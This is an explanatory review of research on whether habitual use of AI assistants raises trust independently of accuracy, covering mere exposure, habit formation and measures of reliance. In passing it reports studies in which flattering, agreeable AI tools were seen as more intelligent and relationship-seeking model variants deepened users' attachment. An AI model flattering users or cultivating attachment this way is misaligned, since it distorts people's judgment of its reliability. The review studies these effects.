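# Does habitual use of AI assistants build trust before users judge reliability?

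## What trust, reliance and habit mean, and how they are measured

Psychologists and engineers who study trust in automation ask why people come to depend on machines, when they depend on them too much, and when they reject good help. Early experiments, from the late 1980s on, used simulated factory controllers. Researchers now apply the same ideas to AI assistants, programs built on large language models that summarise documents, answer questions and write code. Someone who asks an assistant for a summary may never find out whether it was right, whereas a plant operator usually sees a pump fail. There are three competing accounts of what happens to trust under those conditions. People may come to like whatever they encounter often (the mere-exposure account), repetition may turn use into a routine that takes little thought (the habit account), or users may adjust their trust to the results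 they see (the calibrated-trust account).

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm has an AI assistant summarise about five company filings a day. After six months she has read about 600 summaries and forwarded most of them, without ever opening a filing to compare. When a colleague asks, she says she trusts the assistant. She might be describing a feeling about it, an estimate of how often it is right, or only her habit of using it every morning.

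### Trust and reliance

Most researchers on automation start from the definition in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as a user's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. Both conditions are necessary, so trust would not be involved if an analyst could see at a glance whether a summary was faithful, or if an error in it would do her no harm.

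In an older definition, written for organisations in 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, class this willingness as an intention, distinguish it from trust as an attitude, and observe that many questionnaires mix the two. Attitude is the better starting point for a question about habit, because it allows for people who act without a particular intention. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, because trust needs a partner with motives. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, accept that this may be correct but point to evidence that people trust AI systems anyway.

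Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, approving an action or leaving an output unchecked. In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An analyst may forward a summary because she trusts it, or because her meeting starts in four minutes and she has no time to check it.

Trust and reliance do not always go together. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily anyway, partly because it was socially easier to approach than a human expert. Interviews cannot show how common that combination is. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones,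 yet shifted their own judgments about equally after advice from either. People also sometimes report trusting a system but do not use it because the risk worries them.

Habit is a learned link between a situation and an action, so that the situation triggers the action with little thought. Frequent use alone doesn't show that someone has a habit, because the analyst might decide afresh each morning that the summary is good enough to send.

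### Where trust comes from

*Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 101 papers containing 127 experiments and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on the setting, such as the workload and what is at stake. Learned trust comes from experience and from what a person has heard. Part of it exists before the first interaction, and part changes during use.

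Initial trust, which a user brings to the first encounter, therefore draws on all three layers. Lee and See add reputation and gossip as sources. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because they know how engineers train and who regulates them. The analyst may have thought highly of the assistant from the start because her firm paid for it.

The phrase "learned trust" can mislead, because experience with a system need not teach anything about its accuracy. Exposure is the number of encounters, regardless of how they turned out. Ground-truth feedback is information from outside the system that shows whether an output was correct. The analyst has had exposure to 600 summaries and no ground-truth feedback. Reliability is how often the assistant is actually right on this task, which she has never measured. A reliability judgment is her estimate of that rate, such as "about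 nine times in ten", whether she bases it on evidence or on the tone of the prose.

### Why a rise in trust is not itself an error

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the automation's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Suppose the assistant's summaries are faithful 80% of the time, and the analyst's trust, measured on a comparable scale, rises from 60% to 80%. Her trust now matches the assistant's reliability. If it rises further to 95%, she overtrusts by 15 points. If it instead stays at 80% while a software update cuts reliability to 65%, she also overtrusts by 15 points. Researchers therefore have to measure the assistant's reliability to tell whether a change in trust improved calibration.

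Calibrated trust must also change when reliability changes, so a match on one day is not enough. The analyst's trust could drift to 80% through familiarity alone and happen to be right, but familiarity would not lower it after the bad update.

Trust can also match an assistant's average reliability but be wrong for some kinds of filing. Suppose the assistant summarizes 95% of short filings correctly but only 50% of long ones, and two thirds of the filings are short. Its overall reliability is again 80%. An analyst who gives every summary an 80% chance of being correct is right on average but overtrusts the assistant by 30 points on every long filing. Lee and See use "resolution" for how well trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity" for how well it distinguishes particular functions or moments.

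Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and it also has to be interpreted carefully. A user who accepts every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time accepts a wrong answer one time in five. If she can't tell good answers from bad ones and has no better source, accepting them all may still be her best policy.

These calculations treat trust as a percentage, but trust is an attitude. Strictly, a number that can be compared with the system's record is a reliability judgment. A score of 3.4 out of 5 on "I trust this assistant" doesn't correspond to any particular rate of correct answers, so a researcher can use such scores to show that trust rose, but not that it rose too far.

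### Questionnaires

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty measures in use, including sixteen kinds of self-report and nine behavioural measures. The most common method was a questionnaire that researchers had written for their own study, often with a single question, which makes results hard to compare across studies. The best-known published scale, a twelve-item checklist from 2000, is biased towards positive answers.

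Some newer scales are much shorter. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, reports that scores on a three-item scale changed when experimenters varied a system's trustworthiness, and that they predicted people's intention to rely on it. The review adds that a high or low score does not by itself establish good judgment. The scale also combines different things in one score. The item "I am confident in the AI assistant" comes close to an attitude, while "The AI assistant is reliable" is a reliability judgment. This matters for mere exposure because a rising total could mean that users have warmed to the assistant or that they now think it makes fewer mistakes.

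### Advice-taking rates

Behavioural measures avoid asking. In a common design, a participant makes an estimate, sees the machine's recommendation and then answers again. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, explain the usual index, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

Here A is the first answer, R the recommendation and B the final answer. If the analyst expects revenue to grow by 4%, the assistant predicts 10% and she settles on 7%, the weight is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 0.5. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it fully. Typical studies report a mean near 0.3, but that mean can come from a person who always moves three tenths of the way towards the advice or from one who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. Love and colleagues therefore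 recommend looking at the whole distribution.

The index also doesn't account for whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the same is true of two popular rates, the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that users switch after seeing its advice. They favour measures that separate cases by whether the user or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's advice when they began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. A person who always follows the advice scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second.

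Such measures need a first answer to compare with, and the analyst never forms one because she reads the summary instead of the filing. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, and they note that researchers have hardly studied how reliance develops over time. Such measures are also hard to apply to free text. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes, a language model may argue for both options or recommend neither, in which case the user has no single answer to adopt.

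### Checking and approval rates

Checking looks like the more direct sign, but much of it goes unobserved. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Of 368,644 replies to checkable answers, 28.7% asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The rest did neither, but some of those users may have checked elsewhere, which the transcripts do not record. Many of the visible checks are also weak. A user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim, and gets no independent evidence of whether it is true.

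A low checking rate can also be sensible. Suppose a check takes the analyst five minutes and always catches an error, and she loses an hour to each error she misses. At 80% reliability, she would lose an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes by skipping the check, so she should check. At 95% she would lose only three minutes, so she should not. We would therefore expect checking to decline under calibrated trust if the system is reliable, and under habit whether or not it is. Workload and boredom also affect the rate. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that busy people default to relying on the machine and that under-occupied people check more.

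Approval rates can be measured when a system asks permission to act. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs commands for a programmer, and may first ask for approval from its operator, the person responsible for checking, approving or stopping its actions. Imagine 200 requests, of which 190 are sound and ten are harmful. A careful operator who catches every harmful request approves 95%. An operator who never reads them approves 100%. A third, who rejects ten at random to look diligent, also approves 95% but stops an average of only 0.5 harmful requests. The rate is informative only if someone has judged the requests independently. Even then, the same choice can go with high trust in one person and low trust in another, as Stites and colleagues note of reliance in general.

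### Four readings of the question

The suggestion that habitual use builds trust before users judge reliability can mean four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Trust may be high before first use. If the analyst trusted the assistant on her first morning and her trust changed little over the next six months, her use would have accompanied her trust without building it.

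On the most literal reading of the question, trust may grow with use when users get no evidence of the system's accuracy. Evidence for this would have to show the same person's trust rising over time (within-person change) in conditions where she could not have learned how often the system was right.

Reliance may become automatic while trust stays the same. The analyst would rate her trust in the assistant the same in June as in January, but by June she no longer hesitates before forwarding a summary.

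Users may judge reliability all along, but from poor cues. One cue is fluency, because quality is hard to tell from correctness in polished text. Another is agreement. Raees and Papangelis warn that a user may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with her, and Everett and colleagues cite work in which people saw flattering, agreeable AI tools as more intelligent. Authoritative language might be a third. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. But users were somewhat more likely to question the answers with such appeals, so the data do not show that this language makes people less critical.

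| Reading | Trust ratings | Checking | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High initial trust | High on day one, then roughly flat | Rare from the start | New users start low and climb |
| Growth without evidence | Rise with exposure while outcomes stay hidden | Falls as ratings rise | Ratings stay flat while outcomes stay hidden |
| Automatic reliance | Flat | Falls anyway | Checking returns as soon as trust drops |
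| Judgment from poor cues | Follow fluency or agreement | Rare when the answer reads well or pleases | Ratings follow accuracy, whatever the style |

More than one row may hold for the same person, and the results of a single survey can be consistent with all of them. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who used it more than once a week averaged 3.43, and the rest 2.85. Use may have raised their trust, or students who trusted it from the outset may have used it more. Overall trust correlated most strongly with confidence in the chatbot's ability to give references, which it was known to make up, so students seem to have judged it from a poor cue. One postgraduate told the interviewers that his trust had grown until he looked up the references and found that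 they did not exist.

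## Mere exposure: whether familiarity alone raises trust

If the analyst's trust grew over six months without her ever checking a summary, familiarity may have been the cause. Psychologists have tested this mere-exposure account mostly with words, shapes and faces. Unlike these, an AI assistant can make mistakes that harm the user.

### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, defined mere exposure as any condition that makes a stimulus accessible to a person's perception. He proposed that repeated exposure is enough to improve the person's attitude towards the stimulus.

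Zajonc told 72 participants that they were learning to pronounce foreign words. Each participant saw ten "Turkish" words on cards, for about two seconds each time, and repeated each word after the experimenter. Two of the words appeared once, two appeared twice, and the others appeared five, ten or 25 times. Zajonc then added two words they had never seen, said that all the words were adjectives, and asked participants to guess how good each one's meaning was, from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). He rotated the words across participants so that a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result by itself. All twelve words got better ratings from participants who had seen them at least five times than from those who had seen them twice or less.

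The effect might have come from practice in saying the words, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that participants only looked at. Eleven of the twelve characters showed the effect. He then used yearbook photographs and asked participants how much they might like each man, and nine of the twelve photographs showed it.

In the word and character experiments, ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. If the analyst's attitude followed this curve, half of the rise between her first summary and her 600th would happen by the 25th (log 25 / log 600 ≈ 0.5), at the end of her first week. But Zajonc stopped at 25 exposures, so his data can't show whether the curve continues to 600.

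### How large the effect is and where it stops

Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, a reference article, summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis covered roughly 200 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking (0.26² ≈ 0.07). The effect was larger for complex and unfamiliar stimuli, and for those that participants saw only briefly.

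In 2017 Montoya and colleagues fitted 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises, peaks and then falls. The simplest equation with this shape is:

liking = a + bn − cn²

Here n is the number of exposures, and b and c are positive, so liking peaks at n = b / (2c). Liking rose and then fell in this way for things people saw but not for things they heard.

The effect of exposure peaks at different points for different stimuli. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) write in *Headlines win elections* that the effect is usually reliable at about ten exposures and can reverse for some stimuli, especially from 30 onwards. In their own experiments, participants clicked through 40 pages of an invented newspaper to follow share prices, and every headline contained the name Smith or Jones. One name appeared in 38 of the 40 headlines, or in all 40 in the last experiment. Participants then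 voted for one of the two, and 82% chose the frequent name when the news was neutral or mildly positive. In two experiments that balanced good and bad news, 63% and 69% did so. When the news was clearly bad, 42% did, which was not reliably different from chance. Exposure can therefore still have an effect well past 30 encounters, but unpleasant content can cancel it.

The effect of exposure also depends on the starting attitude. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours over several sessions. All the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones became more pleasant. A user who finds an assistant irritating may get used to it without liking it any better. The effect does not always appear with faces, which were among Zajonc's original materials. The Psychologist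 reports on a team that failed to find it and suspected that participants were reluctant to say they liked or disliked someone from a face.

### Why repetition might produce liking

One explanation for the mere exposure effect is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. Each encounter makes the next one easier, and that ease feels slightly pleasant. People don't notice where the feeling comes from, so they attribute it to the object and conclude that they like it.

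If the fluency explanation is right, the effect should be strongest when people can't remember the earlier encounters, because they then have no other explanation for the feeling. Bornstein's results fit that prediction, but in the earlier experiments the exposures people didn't notice were usually also the brief ones. *Exposure Is Not Enough* kept exposure time equal and found the effect only when participants were aware of what they saw. This matters for the analyst because she knows she uses the assistant every morning. If the fluency explanation is right, she could attribute the ease to practice, and the effect on her should be weak.

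The other explanation is that new things make people wary, and the wariness fades if nothing bad follows. Zajonc measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while 14 people looked at his invented words. Their response to a word shrank over its first seven or eight appearances and then levelled off. Less arousal could mean that they felt safer, or only that they were paying less attention.

### From liking to trust

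Four premises lead from these results to trust in an AI assistant:

1. Using an assistant amounts to repeated exposure to it.
2. Repeated exposure makes users like it more.
3. Users who like it more also trust it more.
4. None of this requires information about whether its answers were right.

Daily use involves rewards as well as repeated exposure. Zajonc's participants gained nothing by looking at a character, and he accepted that rewards improve attitudes on their own. An assistant that saves the analyst half an hour each morning rewards her every time, so she may warm to it for that reason. She also reads a different summary each time, and only the assistant's name, screen and writing style recur. The newspaper experiments suggest that a recurring name can be enough, since the headlines around it kept changing.

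Liking plausibly grows over the first week or so of use. Simply Psychology describes a classroom experiment that is closer to everyday life than studies with cards and slides. Four similar-looking women attended a lecture course 0, 5, 10 or 15 times without speaking to the students. At the end of term, the students rated the most frequent visitor as the most attractive. But 15 encounters is far fewer than 600, and Pfister and colleagues observe that current models cannot easily account for very high numbers of exposures.

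The step from liking to trust has the least support. The students did not depend on the visitor for anything, whereas users depend on an assistant. The newspaper experiments show that exposure can change judgments of character, because participants rated the frequent name as more active and assertive, but an assertive politician or assistant is not necessarily reliable.

In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Stephanie Merritt (2011) showed participants video clips that put them in a good or bad mood, then had them do an X-ray screening task with a fictitious automated aid. Happiness raised both liking for the aid and trust in it throughout the task. Liking was the only significant predictor of reliance early on, and trust predicted it later. Participants' estimates of the aid's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any time, although they may have had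 an indirect effect through trust.

These results support part of the argument, since a feeling unrelated to the aid's accuracy raised trust. They do not show that liking raises trust, because mood may have raised liking and trust separately. A later experiment in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026), a dissertation that Merritt supervised, casts doubt on the effect of mood. It again used an X-ray screening aid and tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear, but emotions had no significant relationship with trust or reliance. Initial trust depended strongly on a person's general tendency to trust machines, which fits the possibility that users' trust predates their use of the aid.

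Asking users why they trust a system may not reveal whether familiarity is the cause. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) studied implicit attitudes, which are automatic associations that people may be unable to report, and concluded that users may not be able to explain accurately why they trust automation as much as they do. Someone whose trust came from familiarity might sincerely credit the assistant's accuracy. Someone whose trust came from mood or temperament might do the same, so the finding is not evidence for familiarity in particular.

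The last premise, that no information about accuracy is involved, is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the safety explanation says users relax when nothing bad has happened, and that can itself be evidence of accuracy. Suppose the analyst's colleagues notice and report one error in fifty. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the chance of a complaint about any one summary is 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4%. If it is right 95% of the time, the chance is 0.1%. The chance of no complaints about her first week's 25 summaries is 90% at the lower reliability and 98% at the higher, so she learns almost nothing from a week without complaints. Over six months and 600 summaries, the chances are 9% and 55%. Six months without complaints is therefore fair evidence that the assistant is good, and her trust could grow on that evidence even if she never opens a filing.

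### Repeated statements and the illusory truth effect

Repetition affects belief as well as liking. In the illusory truth effect, which researchers at Villanova and Temple universities identified in 1977, people judge a false statement more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. The usual explanation is again that familiar statements are easier to process (fluency) and that people take this ease as a sign of truth.

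This effect concerns the statement that people have heard before, so it doesn't show that exposure can raise trust in an assistant without first making people like it. If five summaries in a row mention that a retailer's debt is falling, the analyst may come to believe that it is. But the assistant's reliability is how often it is right across hundreds of different statements, most of which she reads once. Repeating one of them gives her no impression of how often the assistant is right.

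Familiarity could raise trust indirectly. If an assistant often repeats its claims, more of them may seem true to a user, who may then conclude that the assistant is usually right. To test this, an experimenter could give two groups equally accurate answers, repeat claims for only one group, and ask both groups how often the assistant was right.

### What the account predicts

On the mere-exposure account, trust rises with the number of encounters, most steeply at first, regardless of the system's accuracy and even when users get no feedback. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of encounters while keeping the system's performance fixed. They could give newcomers 1, 5 or 25 encounters with an assistant that is right either 60% or 95% of the time, using questions participants can't judge for themselves and never revealing whether the answers were right. Participants would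 then rate separately how much they like the assistant, how much they trust it and how reliable they think it is.

If mere exposure raises trust, trust should rise by the same amount at both levels of accuracy. If trust stayed flat over those 25 encounters, the account would be wrong about trust, and if liking rose anyway, the mistake would be in assuming that liking raises trust. Some single-session experiments report flat reliance without feedback, but this is weaker evidence against the account because people can trust a system more without relying on it more. The test also has to come early, because after hundreds of encounters the account is consistent with liking rising, leveling off or falling.

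Studies of trust in robots and AI have often varied something other than familiarity. *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?* gave participants three trials in which a robot behaved reliably or unreliably, then let them choose a robot for a fourth. Their trust ratings depended on the robot's reliability, which the study calls the dominant driver of trust. Because the number of trials was fixed at three, the study could not show whether more encounters would have raised trust in both reliable and unreliable robots.

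In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 American adults read three short news passages, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI, such as a program that detects cervical cancer, and half read about other science, such as a treatment for ovarian cancer. Readers trusted the AI advances less than the others, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. The gap did not depend on how much they already knew, which is weak evidence against the idea that familiarity removes suspicion. But each person read each passage once, and no group went without news, so the experiment compares AI news with other science news, not different amounts of exposure. Surveys that link familiarity to trust do not show which came first.

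### Novelty wearing off

A new assistant may also impress people because it is new. If excitement inflates their initial trust, repeated use should lower that trust even when users can't see the outcomes, whereas mere exposure predicts that trust will rise. Nikolova and Angrisani's results make this plausible. In medicine, differences in excitement statistically accounted for about half of the trust gap, which suggests that excitement and trust go together, and excitement tends to fade.

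Zajonc addressed the related problem that people and animals turn towards new things in preference to familiar ones. He replied that they may be checking for danger, and cited experiments in which the stimuli one group explored most were those another group liked least. Heavy use of an assistant in the first week could likewise be exploration. His explanation accounts well for curiosity, but not for users who are delighted with a new assistant from the start.

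Both trends could occur in different people. Zajonc's participants rated unfamiliar words, characters and faces slightly below neutral, so the ratings had room to rise, whereas repetition did not make Delplanque's very pleasant odours any more appealing. Wary users might therefore warm to an assistant while enthusiasts cool. Averaging the two groups could show no change and hide both trends.

The timing of a decline would help distinguish the explanations. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor model of mere exposure, in which people first learn that something is harmless and later get bored with it. Under that model, liking should rise before it falls, whereas fading novelty should lower trust from the first few encounters.

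## Habit: how repeated use becomes automatic

Mere exposure would change how the analyst feels about her assistant. Habit could change what she does while leaving her feelings as they were.

### How a cue comes to trigger an action

*A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) gives the example of someone who buys a newspaper every morning with her coffee. At first she has a goal, such as finding out the news. After enough mornings, seeing the barista triggers the purchase without the goal. The cue for a habit can be a place, a person or the preceding action.

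For the analyst, the cue is a finished summary at the start of the day, the action is forwarding it, and the reward is half an hour saved. Wood and Rünger (2016) explain in *Psychology of Habit* that each repetition slightly strengthens the link in memory between cue and action. Reward strengthens it further, because the brain releases a burst of dopamine when an outcome is better than expected. The bursts fade as the reward becomes predictable, but the link remains.

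Computational models often treat habit learning as trial and error, in which a person stores a value V for an action in a given situation and corrects it after each outcome:

new V = old V + α(r − old V)

Here r is the reward and α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. If V starts at zero, α is 0.1 and every forwarded summary brings a reward of 1, V reaches 0.65 after ten summaries and 0.93 after 25. The analyst saves the half hour whether or not the summary is right, so an unnoticed error strengthens her habit as much as a correct summary does. The equation may only partly explain habits, because Wood and Rünger cite studies in which people who relied more on this kind of learning were no more prone to habits.

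Once a habit has formed, people may repeat the action even when they no longer value the result. In one experiment that Wood and Rünger describe, cinema-goers who usually ate popcorn during films ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. In a campus meeting room, people with the same habit ate little of the stale popcorn.

Laboratory evidence for this insensitivity is mixed. In the standard test, participants learn to choose a food when they see a certain picture, eat as much of that food as they like, and then see the picture again. Some experiments found that well-trained participants kept choosing food they no longer wanted. But *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* found no robust differences between its groups on such a test, even after prolonged training, and questioned whether the test is a definitive measure of habit.

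Repetition does not always produce a habit. Wood and Rünger report that people who planned their choices around likely outcomes were less likely to form one. An analyst who asks each morning whether each filing is long or odd enough to open might still be making deliberate choices after years of using the assistant.

### How long it takes

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, followed the process in daily life. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduates, to choose a healthy action they did not already do and to attach it to a daily event, such as eating fruit with lunch. For 84 days the volunteers reported on a website whether they had done it and how automatic it felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. Lally and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

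automaticity on day x = a − b·e^(−cx)

The score levels off at a, b is its total rise from the starting value, and c is how fast it rises. The median values were 35, 30 and 0.042. A person with exactly those values would start at 5, reach 22 by day 20 and 33 by day 68, and gain almost nothing after that. Early repetitions therefore raise the score much more than later ones.

The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Among those 39, the median estimated time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254. For at least a quarter of them, the estimated time was longer than the study, so it depends on the curve continuing as fitted. PCI RR's *How much practice is needed before daily actions are performed* describes a plan to repeat the study with 800 people.

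*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits, most of them at high risk of bias. In one of those studies, the median time to form a habit was 59 days, with a range from 4 to 335, but only 23% of participants reached the study's threshold for a habit.

These figures are only a rough guide to the analyst's case, because she forwards five summaries a day, whereas Lally's volunteers acted once a day. She would pass 66 repetitions in under three weeks and 66 working days in about three months. Six months is therefore enough time for a habit to form, whether repetitions or days matter, though unlike the volunteers, she was not trying to form one.

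Lally and colleagues also found that missing one day lowered the automaticity score by only 0.29 points. By the same logic, checking one summary a month against its filing would catch some errors but hardly weaken the analyst's habit of forwarding the rest.

### Measuring habit

Lally's scores came from the Self-Report Habit Index, a questionnaire with twelve statements about an action, such as "I do without thinking" and "I would find hard not to do". Lally and colleagues used only the seven statements about automaticity, leaving out those about past repetition or whether the action is part of the person's identity.

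Some scales measure habit by having people rate how automatic an action feels, but people may not notice what they do without thinking. Wood and Rünger add that these scales often leave out what triggers the action. They think it is probably better to show people the cue and measure how quickly the action comes to mind.

How often someone uses an assistant is a worse measure of habit. If automaticity levels off, the 500th use adds far less to it than the fifth, yet both add one to a count. *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* found that how often people attended a class did not significantly predict how automatic going became, whereas enjoyment did. But participants attended only seven times on average, which may be too few for frequency to show an effect.

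Starting an action can also be more or less habitual than carrying it out. Rebar et al. (2025) questioned people about their behaviour six times a day for a week. Habit prompted 65% of the actions and guided how people performed 88%, and 76% matched what people intended. The analyst might decide deliberately each morning to use the assistant, then forward its summaries automatically. A log of how often she opens it would not record the automatic forwarding, which is what matters for overreliance. Because habit and intention usually agree, researchers can separate them only when they conflict.

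### Habit in studies of technology use

Research on information systems long assumed that people use a system because they intend to. Limayem and colleagues (2007), in *How Habit Limits the Predictive Power of Intention*, argued that this is plausible for a new system but less so for one that people already use often. They found that habit weakens the link between intention and use. A simple equation shows what that means:

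use = p × intention + q × habit − s × intention × habit

A one-point rise in intention then adds p − (s × habit) to use. If p is 0.6 and s is 0.1, the rise adds 0.5 for someone with a habit score of 1 and only 0.1 for someone with a score of 5.

The link could also weaken if nearly all habitual users intend to continue, because intentions that hardly vary cannot predict much. But other evidence makes habit the more likely explanation. Wood and Rünger cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies that changed people's intentions. Behaviour also changed if people did it only occasionally, such as enrolling on a course, but not if they could repeat it into a habit, such as wearing a seat belt.

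In *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012) added habit to a widely used model of why people adopt technology, and called the new version UTAUT2. They surveyed 1,512 users of mobile internet and measured their use four months later. The new model accounted for 52% of the variation in use, up from 40%, and for 74% of the variation in intention, up from 56%. They also added enjoyment and value for money to the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to habit alone.

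Many researchers have since applied UTAUT2 to ChatGPT and similar tools. In *Learners’ Acceptance of ChatGPT in School*, Conrad and Nuebel surveyed 506 German school students and found that habit was among the strong predictors of intention. In *Exploring graduate students’ acceptance and use of generative AI*, Yıldırım-Samuk and Altay (2026) found that habit and intention were the most important predictors of use. But in *What factors affect the adoption intention and actual use*, a survey of 361 university students in Pakistan, students with stronger habits had weaker intentions to adopt ChatGPT.

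These surveys are weak evidence that habit drives use, because a student typically answers the habit and intention questions in one sitting. For example, one item might read "Using ChatGPT has become natural to me" and another "I will keep using ChatGPT". A student who used it yesterday and the day before may agree with both because she is thinking of the same two days. She may even infer her intention from her habit. Wood and Rünger report that people with stronger habits were more certain of their intentions and more convinced that goals guided their behaviour, although their intentions and goals predicted it poorly. A strong statistical path from habit to intention may therefore reflect how people explain their own behaviour.

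### Reliance without trust

Habit can explain why people leave an assistant's output unchecked even if their trust in it never rose. The analyst could read that AI summaries often contain invented figures, lower her trust rating from 4 to 2, and still open the assistant first the next morning. The students who told interviewers that they relied heavily on AI but trusted it little show that people can rely on it without much trust. However, they gave reasons for relying on it, so they may have done so by choice rather than out of habit.

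Habit also affects which options people consider. Wood and Rünger describe experiments in which people with a strong habit of driving or cycling looked up less information and considered fewer alternatives before choosing how to travel. Drawing their attention to the decision helped for a while, but they returned to the habitual choice as they made more decisions. The analyst may likewise leave a filing unopened without deciding to, because opening it doesn't come to mind.

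Trust might still follow from habit. If people infer their intentions from what they do often, the analyst may likewise infer that she trusts the assistant because she has forwarded 600 summaries. Wood and Rünger add that well-practised actions feel easy and that people tend to like what feels easy. The studies they cite are about intentions and liking, so applying them to trust is speculative. If they do apply, trust would grow from use without any evidence of accuracy, but only after reliance had become automatic.

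### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and one can occur without the other. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with AI. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

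In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was only four points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. Participants' sadness when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues used as a sign of wanting, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster for the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

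Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Random changes in both measures would put about a quarter of people in that group, so the figure means little on its own. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

The experiment shows that attachment to an AI can grow while its appeal declines, which is hard to explain if attachment depends only on liking. It does not show that anyone formed a habit. Sadness at parting is not evidence of one, because a habit in the strict sense requires no feeling, and the researchers set the schedule on which participants talked to the AI. Participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful at any stage, so they did not mistake their attachment for usefulness.

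### What the account predicts

If reliance is a habit, it should depend on the situation. Wood and Neal describe students whose everyday habits, such as reading the newspaper, broke down when they moved to a new university, and changes in their goals could not explain the disruption. Similarly, the analyst would forward summaries unread at her own desk but check the same assistant's work more carefully in a client's office. Her trust in the assistant would be the same in both places, so it would not explain the difference. Users would also scrutinize a coding agent's permission prompt less if it always looked the same.

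Some heavy users do not fit this prediction easily. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults who depended on chatbots used them in many contexts, whether or not a chatbot was appropriate. Their cue may be one that arises in many contexts, such as feeling stuck, but an explanation that allows any cue would be impossible to refute. These users may instead believe that chatbots are good at everything.

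Habitual reliance should also outlast a fall in trust and respond slowly to news about accuracy. In the learning equation, V falls only after a reward smaller than V. If the analyst reads in a memo that the assistant's error rate has doubled, using it still saves half an hour, so V does not fall. Even if an error wiped out one morning's reward, V would fall only from 0.93 to 0.84. The analyst could still override the habit. Wood and Rünger report that thinking "Don't do it" and watching for slips worked better than other strategies people used in daily life, although it did not weaken the habit.

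If users keep relying on an assistant for a while after their trust in it falls, the cause could be habit, but it could also be a lack of time to check. To test this, an experimenter could tell half of a group of regular users that the assistant has become less accurate, and change the screen layout for half of the informed users and half of the uninformed users. If habit causes the delay, informed users with the new layout should start checking sooner than those with the old one. If lack of time causes it, the layout should make no difference. The uninformed users would show how much checking a new layout prompts without any bad news.

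## Calibrated trust: learning from the outcomes a user sees

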